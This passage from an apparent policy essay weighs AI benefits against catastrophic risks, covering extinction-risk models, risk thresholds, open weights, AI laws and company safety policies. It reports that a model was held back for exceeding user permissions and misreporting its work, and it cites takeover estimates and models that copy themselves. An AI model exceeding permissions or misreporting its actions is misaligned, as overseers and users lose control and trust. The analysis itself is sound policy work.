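In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different rewards. In the table, a higher coefficient means extra money loses its value faster as people get richer.

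| Curvature coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth raises well-being from 6 to 7 at most, which can't be worth more than a one in seven chance of death. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half that because people would have been getting richer without AI, at 2% a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. Jones found this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the top row.

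Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does, because in the model extra years of life don't lose their value as extra income does. If AI would let people live 200 years instead of 100, accepting any risk of immediate death below 50% would still raise the average lifespan. For coefficients of 2 and 3, the table's figures are lower than 50% because Jones gives less weight to later years. But every figure in those two columns depends on AI doubling life expectancy, which no regulator could assume about a particular AI model.

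### The sum for an ordinary model

Jones's condition also works for a less spectacular product. Suppose a model permanently raises everyone's consumption by 0.1%, with a one-off chance p of killing everyone. For each year of life ahead, a person gains 0.001 of a year's consumption and stands to lose six years' worth. The two are equal when

p × 6 = 0.001, so p = 1 in 6,000

A regulator that accepted Jones's value of life should refuse the model if the risk were any higher. Even that limit is too lenient for most models, because the gain is unlikely to be permanent. If a rival would have released an equally good model a year later, approval gives people the benefit one year earlier but risks all their remaining years. Someone with 40 years to live would risk the equivalent of 240 years of consumption (40 × 6) to gain 0.001 of a year's consumption, so the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 240,000.

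The model's biggest omission is people who haven't been born. If the gain lasted forever, they would share it, and counting them would increase the benefit and the loss in the same proportion. But if the gain lasts only 40 years, future people would lose far more from extinction than they would get from the gain. The acceptable risk is then 1 in 150,000 if humanity would otherwise continue for 1,000 years at its present size, and 1 in 150 million if it would continue for a million years.

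Jones found that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. For unlimited consumption with a coefficient of 2, it lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But when AI also halved the death rate, it raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This second result assumes that people will never find another way to live longer. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same gain a century later, later generations would lose little by waiting, and a 91% chance of extinction would be far too high a risk to take to get it a hundred years sooner.

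Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's odds of dying are the same. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction much worse. His planner also cannot wait for the AI to become safer. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added the possibility of a pause for safety work and of economic growth without advanced AI. He found that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

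### What a reduction in risk is worth

The same method can put a value on safety measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, valued a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

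How much people should spend depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which cannot be removed. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them. If the initial risk were 0.1% and the main case's other assumptions stayed the same, spending would not be worthwhile.

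None of this counts future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave them out of the official case for preventing catastrophes. They reason that counting all future people would justify ruinous sacrifices today, which voters would not accept, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

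In the earlier example, a regulator's six-month review cost $2.5 billion in delayed benefits. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the review would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.4 million. But no one could tell whether a review had lowered the risk by that much. An official could use the same calculation to justify almost any delay, and a developer could claim that its model reduced the risk by the same amount.

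### Objections to expected value

In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, raised a difficulty with such sums. Disasters can have "fat tails", meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows. For example, the probability might fall only 25-fold each time the number of deaths rises a hundredfold.

| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
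| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 10 million | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 640 |

Three-quarters of the expected deaths come from the last row, which researchers know least about. Weitzman showed that when people guess from limited data how widely outcomes vary, the expected loss can be infinite. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this happens only under special assumptions about probabilities and about how people value extreme losses. For AI, the world's population caps the number of deaths if the regulator counts only people alive today. The expected number is then finite, but it still depends mostly on guesses about the worst case. Ignoring the last row for lack of good evidence would leave most of the expected deaths out of the estimate.

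The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered what regulators should do when they can't assign probabilities at all, the situation that Carpenter and Ezell fear in AI. He rejects the strict precautionary principle, which forbids any action that could cause serious harm, because inaction can be harmful too. But in *Maximin* (2020) he defends a narrower rule for some catastrophes, under which the regulator picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If release could kill a million people and refusal could cost at most $5 billion, the regulator refuses, without having to estimate whether the chance of those deaths is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

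Taken literally, the rule would also justify refusing a model worth $5 trillion. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to consider what they would give up by taking the precaution and how bad the worst case is. The rule also gives no clear answer if refusal has an equally bad worst case, such as a natural pandemic that the model would have helped doctors contain.

But regulators are rarely completely ignorant. If every credible estimate of the risk lay between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the benefit of a model worth $5 billion would exceed the expected harm in the million-death example at both ends of the range, so the regulator wouldn't need to know which estimate was right. The disagreement matters only when the break-even point falls inside the range.

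Another worry is that expected value lets people win arguments by inventing numbers. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet. Similarly, anyone can claim that a model has a one in a trillion chance of destroying a future containing a billion trillion people, which is an expected loss of a billion lives.

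A regulator can't respond by ignoring all small probabilities. Aviation officials rely on a figure of one in a billion, but they have tests and failure records to support it. A made-up one in a trillion chance has no such support, and it is just as easy to claim that the model would save that future. A regulator could reasonably ask for some mechanism and some evidence before counting such a number for or against approval. But the regulator would then sometimes ignore a real danger because nobody has yet worked out how to study it.

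### Learning before everyone is exposed

A regulator that can't estimate the risk today may learn more by letting a product spread slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose industries adopt a new technology while society is still learning how dangerous it is. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt too much when they don't bear all of the harm. A single rule for every industry helps but usually can't fully correct this.

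Their case for delay depends on harm being hard to undo. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits, with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $100 billion of damage. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of

$20 billion − (0.1 × $100 billion) = $10 billion

Suppose the regulator could instead require a six-month restricted release to 5% of users, which would reveal the flaw if it existed. The delay costs $2.5 billion of the benefit, and a flaw would do only $5 billion of damage before the regulator stopped the release for good. The expected value is now

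(0.9 × $17.5 billion) − (0.1 × $5 billion) = about $15 billion

Both plans pass a simple benefit-risk test, but the slower one is worth 50% more. If the developer could withdraw the model from everyone after only $2 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth about $18 billion and would be the better choice. The value of being able to withdraw a model is another reason to treat hosted models differently from published weights.

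A regulator learns little about the rarest harms from slow adoption. Even if a model had a 1% chance each year of leading to a pandemic, the chance of six months passing without one would be 99.5%.

### Risk ceilings

The main alternative to balancing is a risk ceiling, which writers on AI usually call a risk threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes these thresholds as limits that typically combine the probability of harm with its size. For example, the limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people.

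In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. Risk thresholds are more principled because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid, but they are harder to apply because someone has to estimate the risk. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to set the risk thresholds.

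Converting a risk threshold into a capability threshold can produce a limit too small to test for in practice. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each success has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a pandemic. To keep the extra risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, a model must not raise each person's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. If 1% of people succeed without the model, testers would need well over 100,000 volunteers in each group, with and without the model, to detect a rise to 1.1%.

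Later proposals focus on who sets the limit on acceptable risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly set it in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set "intolerable risk" thresholds for AI, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

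A ceiling on risk has advantages over balancing, because the regulator doesn't have to estimate benefits and a developer can't get a seriously dangerous model approved by promising cures for cancer. But the regulator still has to estimate the probability of harm, as the dispute over bird flu showed, and a margin of safety helps only if it is large enough to cover the experts' disagreement. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest. With a gap that large, satisfying the most pessimistic expert would mean refusing any model whose risk the most optimistic expert put above 1 in 10 million.

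A risk ceiling also implies a judgement about benefits. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, a model at the limit that could start a pandemic killing a million people carries 100 expected deaths. A regulator that refuses a $100 billion model just above the limit gives up about $1 billion for each expected death it prevents, when the same money could save far more lives in hospitals. It would also approve a nearly worthless model just below the limit, despite almost 100 expected deaths. Unless the regulator also limits the total risk, 20 models just below the ceiling could together bring it close to 1 in 500.

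Finally, a simple ceiling doesn't count the risks that a model reduces. Suppose a model adds 2 in 10,000 to the chance of a pandemic by helping criminals, and removes 10 in 10,000 by helping health officials spot outbreaks early. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the risk it adds would keep the model off the market, even though releasing it would make a pandemic less likely. The regulator could instead apply the ceiling to the net change, but it would then have to estimate the protective effect too, which every developer would have a reason to exaggerate.

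### Open-weight models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the risks on both sides of the decision to publish the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compared publication with keeping similar models on company servers behind good safeguards, and guessed that publication would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

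Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the total also depends heavily on how far the increase exceeds 0.1 points, and on worse pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

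He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. To match the damage, releasing the weights would have to raise output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than keeping the same model on the developer's servers would.

Greenblatt still concludes that publication would probably do more good than harm, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion, on average across all outcomes. Open weights could lower that toll by letting outside researchers study and alter advanced models, and perhaps by alerting the public to what AI can do. Publication would prevent more deaths than it caused if each year of it lowered the expected toll by more than one part in 16,000.

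No one can measure such a small effect, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt notes that open weights might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, and that smaller models would provide much of the benefit with less danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He won't campaign for publication, because publication would impose "a large tax in blood" for a doubtful reduction in a later risk. He thinks publication will probably do more harm than good once models can greatly accelerate AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, but he is unsure whether campaigning against it would be wise even then.

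His estimates show that there are options besides publishing or refusing. He thinks developers could perhaps halve the danger, or cut it to a third, by removing virology from a model's training data or making the model unlearn it. Better checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk, at least until models can help with advanced weapons research. A regulator could require data filtering without deciding whether Greenblatt is right about a takeover.

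### Superintelligence and the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more extreme argument, in which both building a technology and waiting could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

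In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk p below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. This is the effect that Jones found, but with a far larger gain in lifespan and no discount for distant years.

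Bostrom's later models account for the fact that few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of a very long life. They also include the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. The two effects almost cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. If research halved the risk each year instead, the best delay would be 2.6 years.

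Bostrom's preferred strategy is closer to approval regulation than readers might expect from his 97% figure. He would often build the system quickly, then pause before full deployment, because researchers can make much faster progress on safety once they have the real system to study. In one of his models, they test the system repeatedly during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch. The best pause typically lasts from a few months to a few years.

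The argument counts only people already alive. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Living people's interests also differ, since a child has far more to lose from an early launch than an 80-year-old does. In the version of the paper he posted to an online forum, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said a complete judgement would need to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

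For a regulator, the useful part of Bostrom's argument is that delay can also kill people. If approving a model would end disease and ageing one day sooner, it could save up to 170,000 lives. That equals the expected number of deaths, among people alive today, from a 1 in 48,000 chance of human extinction. But holding back a model for a day delays those cures by a day only if nothing else is slowing them down. In the earlier example of a laboratory searching for a drug, a six-month delay set the drug back by only three months. Holding back a model that only wrote better business letters wouldn't delay the cures at all.

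## How do current AI rules and company policies treat benefits?

European and American laws on frontier models don't require regulators to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Some laws limit the risk, and others only require developers to describe it. Developers consider benefits more in their own safety policies, so the companies that sell the models do most of the weighing today.

### Acceptable risk in the European Union

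The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test each model, reduce its systemic risks (roughly, harms that could spread across society), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the definition doesn't include benefits. If a systemic risk is serious enough, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing.

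Elsewhere, the Act requires the Commission to consider how large and likely the benefits of an AI use are before adding it to the list of high-risk uses, which already includes screening job applicants. But the duties for general-purpose models, which have no stated use, include no such step.

Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides which safeguards each tier needs. It then assesses its model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and assess it again.

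The code doesn't fix how much risk is acceptable. Each developer proposes its own risk ceiling and justifies it to the EU's AI Office. A developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is acceptable because its model will speed up cancer research. The code lets developers use "other suitable metrics" in their tiers, but signatories agree to interpret everything in the code in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

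The code encourages developers to find safeguards that preserve a model's benefits, such as a biosecurity filter that doesn't interfere with ordinary biomedical work. Benefits can therefore affect which safeguards a developer chooses, but not whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Under a clause on marginal risk, a developer doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

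### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In its findings, the legislature praises AI's promise for medicine and for predicting wildfires, but the developers' duties don't mention benefits. No official can block a release. A developer breaks the law by ignoring its own plan or misleading the public, whatever the model's risks and benefits.

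SB 53 also has a marginal-risk clause, which excludes the risk from dangerous information a model provides if people can find much the same information in a public source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a library or an ordinary website, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same instructions.

New York came closer to a balancing test. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. American courts have long applied the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases. In a well-known formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If the precaution is to hold back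 a model, the burden is mostly the lost benefit. By that formula, releasing the $5 billion model from the earlier example would be unreasonable if its chance of starting the epidemic was above the break-even point of about 1 in 2,600.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the 2026 amendments removed the ban. As a result, developers would not have to guess what a judge would later call unreasonable. The amendments also removed the phrase that would most clearly have let a court consider a model's benefits before its release.

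### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a possible presidential order on AI. He wanted models that could create vulnerabilities to be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

Drug approval weighs benefit against risk, but Hassett's phrase "proven safe" leaves out benefit. If it meant harmless, the cancer drug Rasonque would fail, and so would every frontier model, because no developer can prove that nobody will misuse its product. If it meant safe enough, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. Either way, showing that a model was useful would not help its developer win approval, so the proposal was closer to aircraft certification than to drug approval.

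The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comments. Görgen also writes that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential council, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. Sacks wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

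Officials drafted an order creating a voluntary review, in which the government would see the most capable models 90 days before launch. The White House invited executives to a signing on 21 May. Trump postponed it that day, after calls with Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. The benefit he had in mind was national advantage, and the harm he feared was largely hypothetical, since developers could have declined the review.

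The revised order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cuts the government's early access to a model to at most 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. That section of the order also cannot be used to require a licence or permit for new models. Sacks presented this as proof that the order was not an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

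The order does not require a comparison of benefit and risk, but it treats models skilled at hacking as potentially useful to defenders too. Developers and the government can choose trusted partners to receive such models early. Agencies must help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including these models where appropriate.

While the order was still a draft, Görgen objected to having the NSA do the testing. The FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies normally keep their findings secret. Secrecy makes sense for a list of unrepaired software flaws, but outsiders can't judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks without knowing how large the risks are.

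In September, Trump and the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with encouraging companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

The drug comparison came up again in October, when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a regulator their products are safe before releasing them. According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he noted that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA and thought AI should face at least that requirement. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) also reported the proposal.

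But much of the billion a drug company spends goes on large trials of whether the drug works, and Hinton's proposal concerned safety. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he thinks AI is too useful in science, medicine and education for anyone to stop developing it. That argument is about AI as a whole, while the test he proposes for each model is about harm.

Congress has also considered stricter rules. According to EY, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require outside audits and incident reports while overriding state laws on model development. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence regardless of its benefits, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*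 that Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor, expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

### Anthropic's proposed power to block models

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for binding rules that would cover its own models. In an essay released with it, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but chose the aviation regulator as his model. He acknowledged that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and that regulators often know too little to make complicated economic trade-offs.

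In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results. A government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if reports were missing, if evaluations were inadequate, or if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards.

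None of the four situations involves benefits, and one of the suggested limits on the agency would stop it from considering them. That limit would require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards and not favour any developer on grounds unrelated to its test record or the four dangers. If two models were equally likely to help a terrorist but one was much better at designing vaccines, the agency would have to treat them alike.

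Such a limit makes sense because an official who could approve a risky model for its benefits could also favour a politically connected company, and benefits are vague enough to justify almost any choice. The proposal accounts for benefits more crudely, by covering only large developers and a short list of dangers, which leaves most of the industry alone.

In October, a confidential draft bill based on the framework leaked. It would let the government block only models that could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. TechSpot mocked the casualty threshold for implying that 49 deaths would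 be acceptable.

Any threshold has that problem, but this one also considers the size of a disaster and ignores its likelihood. As TechSpot describes it, a model with a one in a billion chance of killing 60 people could qualify, while a model certain to kill 40 would not. Whether the first model qualified would depend largely on how a judge interpreted the word "could".

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation, but his plan has no step for weighing a model's benefits. Under the plan, the government could block a model, or stop a company from training or using one internally, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The other principles include evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

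Amodei recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, people asked whether its benefits were worth its risks. He considered that "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation" because developers can make the risk larger or smaller. Drug risks aren't fixed either, but the FDA still had to decide whether natalizumab's benefit justified the risk that remained with restrictions on its use. Amodei accepts that AI's risks will never reach zero, so a regulator would face the same decision.

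Benefits could also come up in court after a disaster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI law. A court might then consider whether releasing the model had been worth the risk, a similar question to the one New York's original bill would have raised before release. Mowshowitz agrees that liability should stay but thinks it isn't enough on its own. No company could pay for a million deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak to deter the worst risks.

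### What company policies allow

Anthropic publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models every three to six months. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires each report to explain whether the company believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", and why. Among the main rules and policies, this requirement is the closest to the FDA's benefit-risk balance. But the policy has no equivalent of the questions in the FDA's table, and it sets no standard of proof for benefits.

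Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because it feared that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Its policy now allows it to argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create, which is called a marginal-risk argument. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

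When Anthropic relies partly on that argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what benefits come from keeping its models or making more capable ones. It must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's policy makes two promises about delaying a model that could automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case.

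The other large developers' frameworks of 2025 give benefits a smaller or vaguer role. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its safety group considers the risk from models already in use, including other companies', but benefits aren't among the listed factors. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

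Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written argument that a model with a dangerous level of capability is safe enough to release. The company warns that its adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The framework's first version, from 2024, mentioned balancing risk reduction against access and innovation but didn't explain how.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework says that the company considers benefits, but its thresholds refer only to risk, and it gives no rule for how much benefit would justify a given level of risk. The most serious threshold is also a test of marginal risk, because it applies when a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe.

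| Policy | Main test | Role of benefits | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Do benefits justify the risks? | The company must explain its judgement | Can help justify going ahead; board and trust must approve if this is a major reason |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Do safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm? | Not a listed factor | Can justify weaker safeguards under stated conditions |
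| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Is the written case for safety adequate? | No rule for weighing them | Adherence may depend on what others do |
| Meta, 2025 | How much would the model help someone cause a catastrophe? | Considered, with no stated weight | Help available elsewhere counts in the test |

The choice of comparator can matter more than the wording of these tests. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by a tenth compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is

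1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times what it was at the start

A fixed comparator avoids this. OpenAI compares the help its models give to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. But the clauses that let a company point to its competitors use current models as the comparator, which can allow the same gradual increase. Several companies could each correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, while their models together created most of the danger.

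A marginal-risk argument also fits poorly with the EU's code, which requires a developer to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable. The developer could argue that those risks are small because criminals would otherwise use another company's model, but the code has no general exception for this argument. Anthropic's policy leaves such conflicts to separate documents on legal compliance.

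### Two models held back

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies because it could find, and potentially exploit, software flaws, MeriTalk reported. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to a summary of Anthropic's policy proposals.

Anthropic in effect weighed benefit against risk, without calling it that. A general release would have helped both defenders and criminals, and keeping the model in the laboratory would have left the flaws unrepaired. Anthropic instead chose who could use the model, which kept part of the benefit and gave criminals less access.

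The value of that head start depended on how soon other models caught up. Suppose the selected companies could repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. If Sacks was right that other models would have similar abilities within six months, they would have repaired

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of the flaws

by then. If other models needed a year, the companies would have repaired 72%. Restricted release was therefore worth more the further ahead Anthropic was, so the company needed to know about its competitors as well as its own model.

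The restriction also had drawbacks. A small hospital had no access to Mythos, even though its software might contain the same flaws as a large company's. Anthropic also decided which firms would get a powerful tool before their competitors. A regulator might have chosen the same firms, but it would probably have had to explain its choice.

OpenAI reportedly held back its newest model that autumn after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within the permissions users gave it. According to IT之家, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at long, difficult tasks but still had weaknesses in respecting permissions and reporting what it had done.

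That was an easier decision than the one about Mythos. A model that exceeds its permissions is both more dangerous and less useful, since a company can't trust it with its files. OpenAI could hope to correct the fault without removing anything customers wanted, much as Boeing could add a second sensor to an aircraft. Mythos, however, was dangerous because it was good at something customers wanted. OpenAI's users also lost little from the delay if they had to wait only a short time for a corrected version, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

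### The developer as judge

In both cases the developer was judging its own product. 虎嗅网 summarises Hinton's objection by saying that a company can't be both player and referee. A developer earns money from a release but would suffer little of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to exaggerate the benefits and play down the risks.

Even honest errors can change the result. Suppose a model is actually worth $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $13 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $13 billion, so the company should hold the model back. If enthusiastic staff estimate the benefit at $10 billion and the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss appears to be $1.3 billion and the release looks clearly worthwhile.

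Anthropic's policy leaves room for a subtler bias. The company may count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit of more capable models. That could be a real benefit if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. But counting it lets the company treat its own success as a public good, and any developer that thinks itself more responsible than the others could do the same. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence also encourages other companies to race.

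The best defence of the companies is that someone has to decide and no regulator currently has the job. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and publishing their reasoning lets critics challenge it. Companies also sometimes decide against their commercial interests. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model until January to improve its security and alignment, Stanton reported. But such delays are voluntary, and Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

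A legal risk ceiling is a stronger reply. If an independent evaluator finds that a model exceeds it, the developer's opinion of the benefits no longer matters. Below the ceiling, the developer can decide whether the product is worth selling, as aircraft makers do. This works only if the evaluator is independent. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator, provided the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that developers might shop for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

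Those evaluators would examine risk, though. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers can dispute any important claim in a risk report, including one about benefits, but measuring the benefits is not part of their task. Drug companies also argue that their products' benefits justify the risks, but FDA reviewers can check that argument against trial results. No frontier developer has to produce comparable evidence that a new model does more good than the one it replaces.

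## What would a workable benefit-risk test for a frontier model look like?

Researchers and AI companies have published several designs for approving frontier models. They differ most in what a regulator must find before a model can go on sale.

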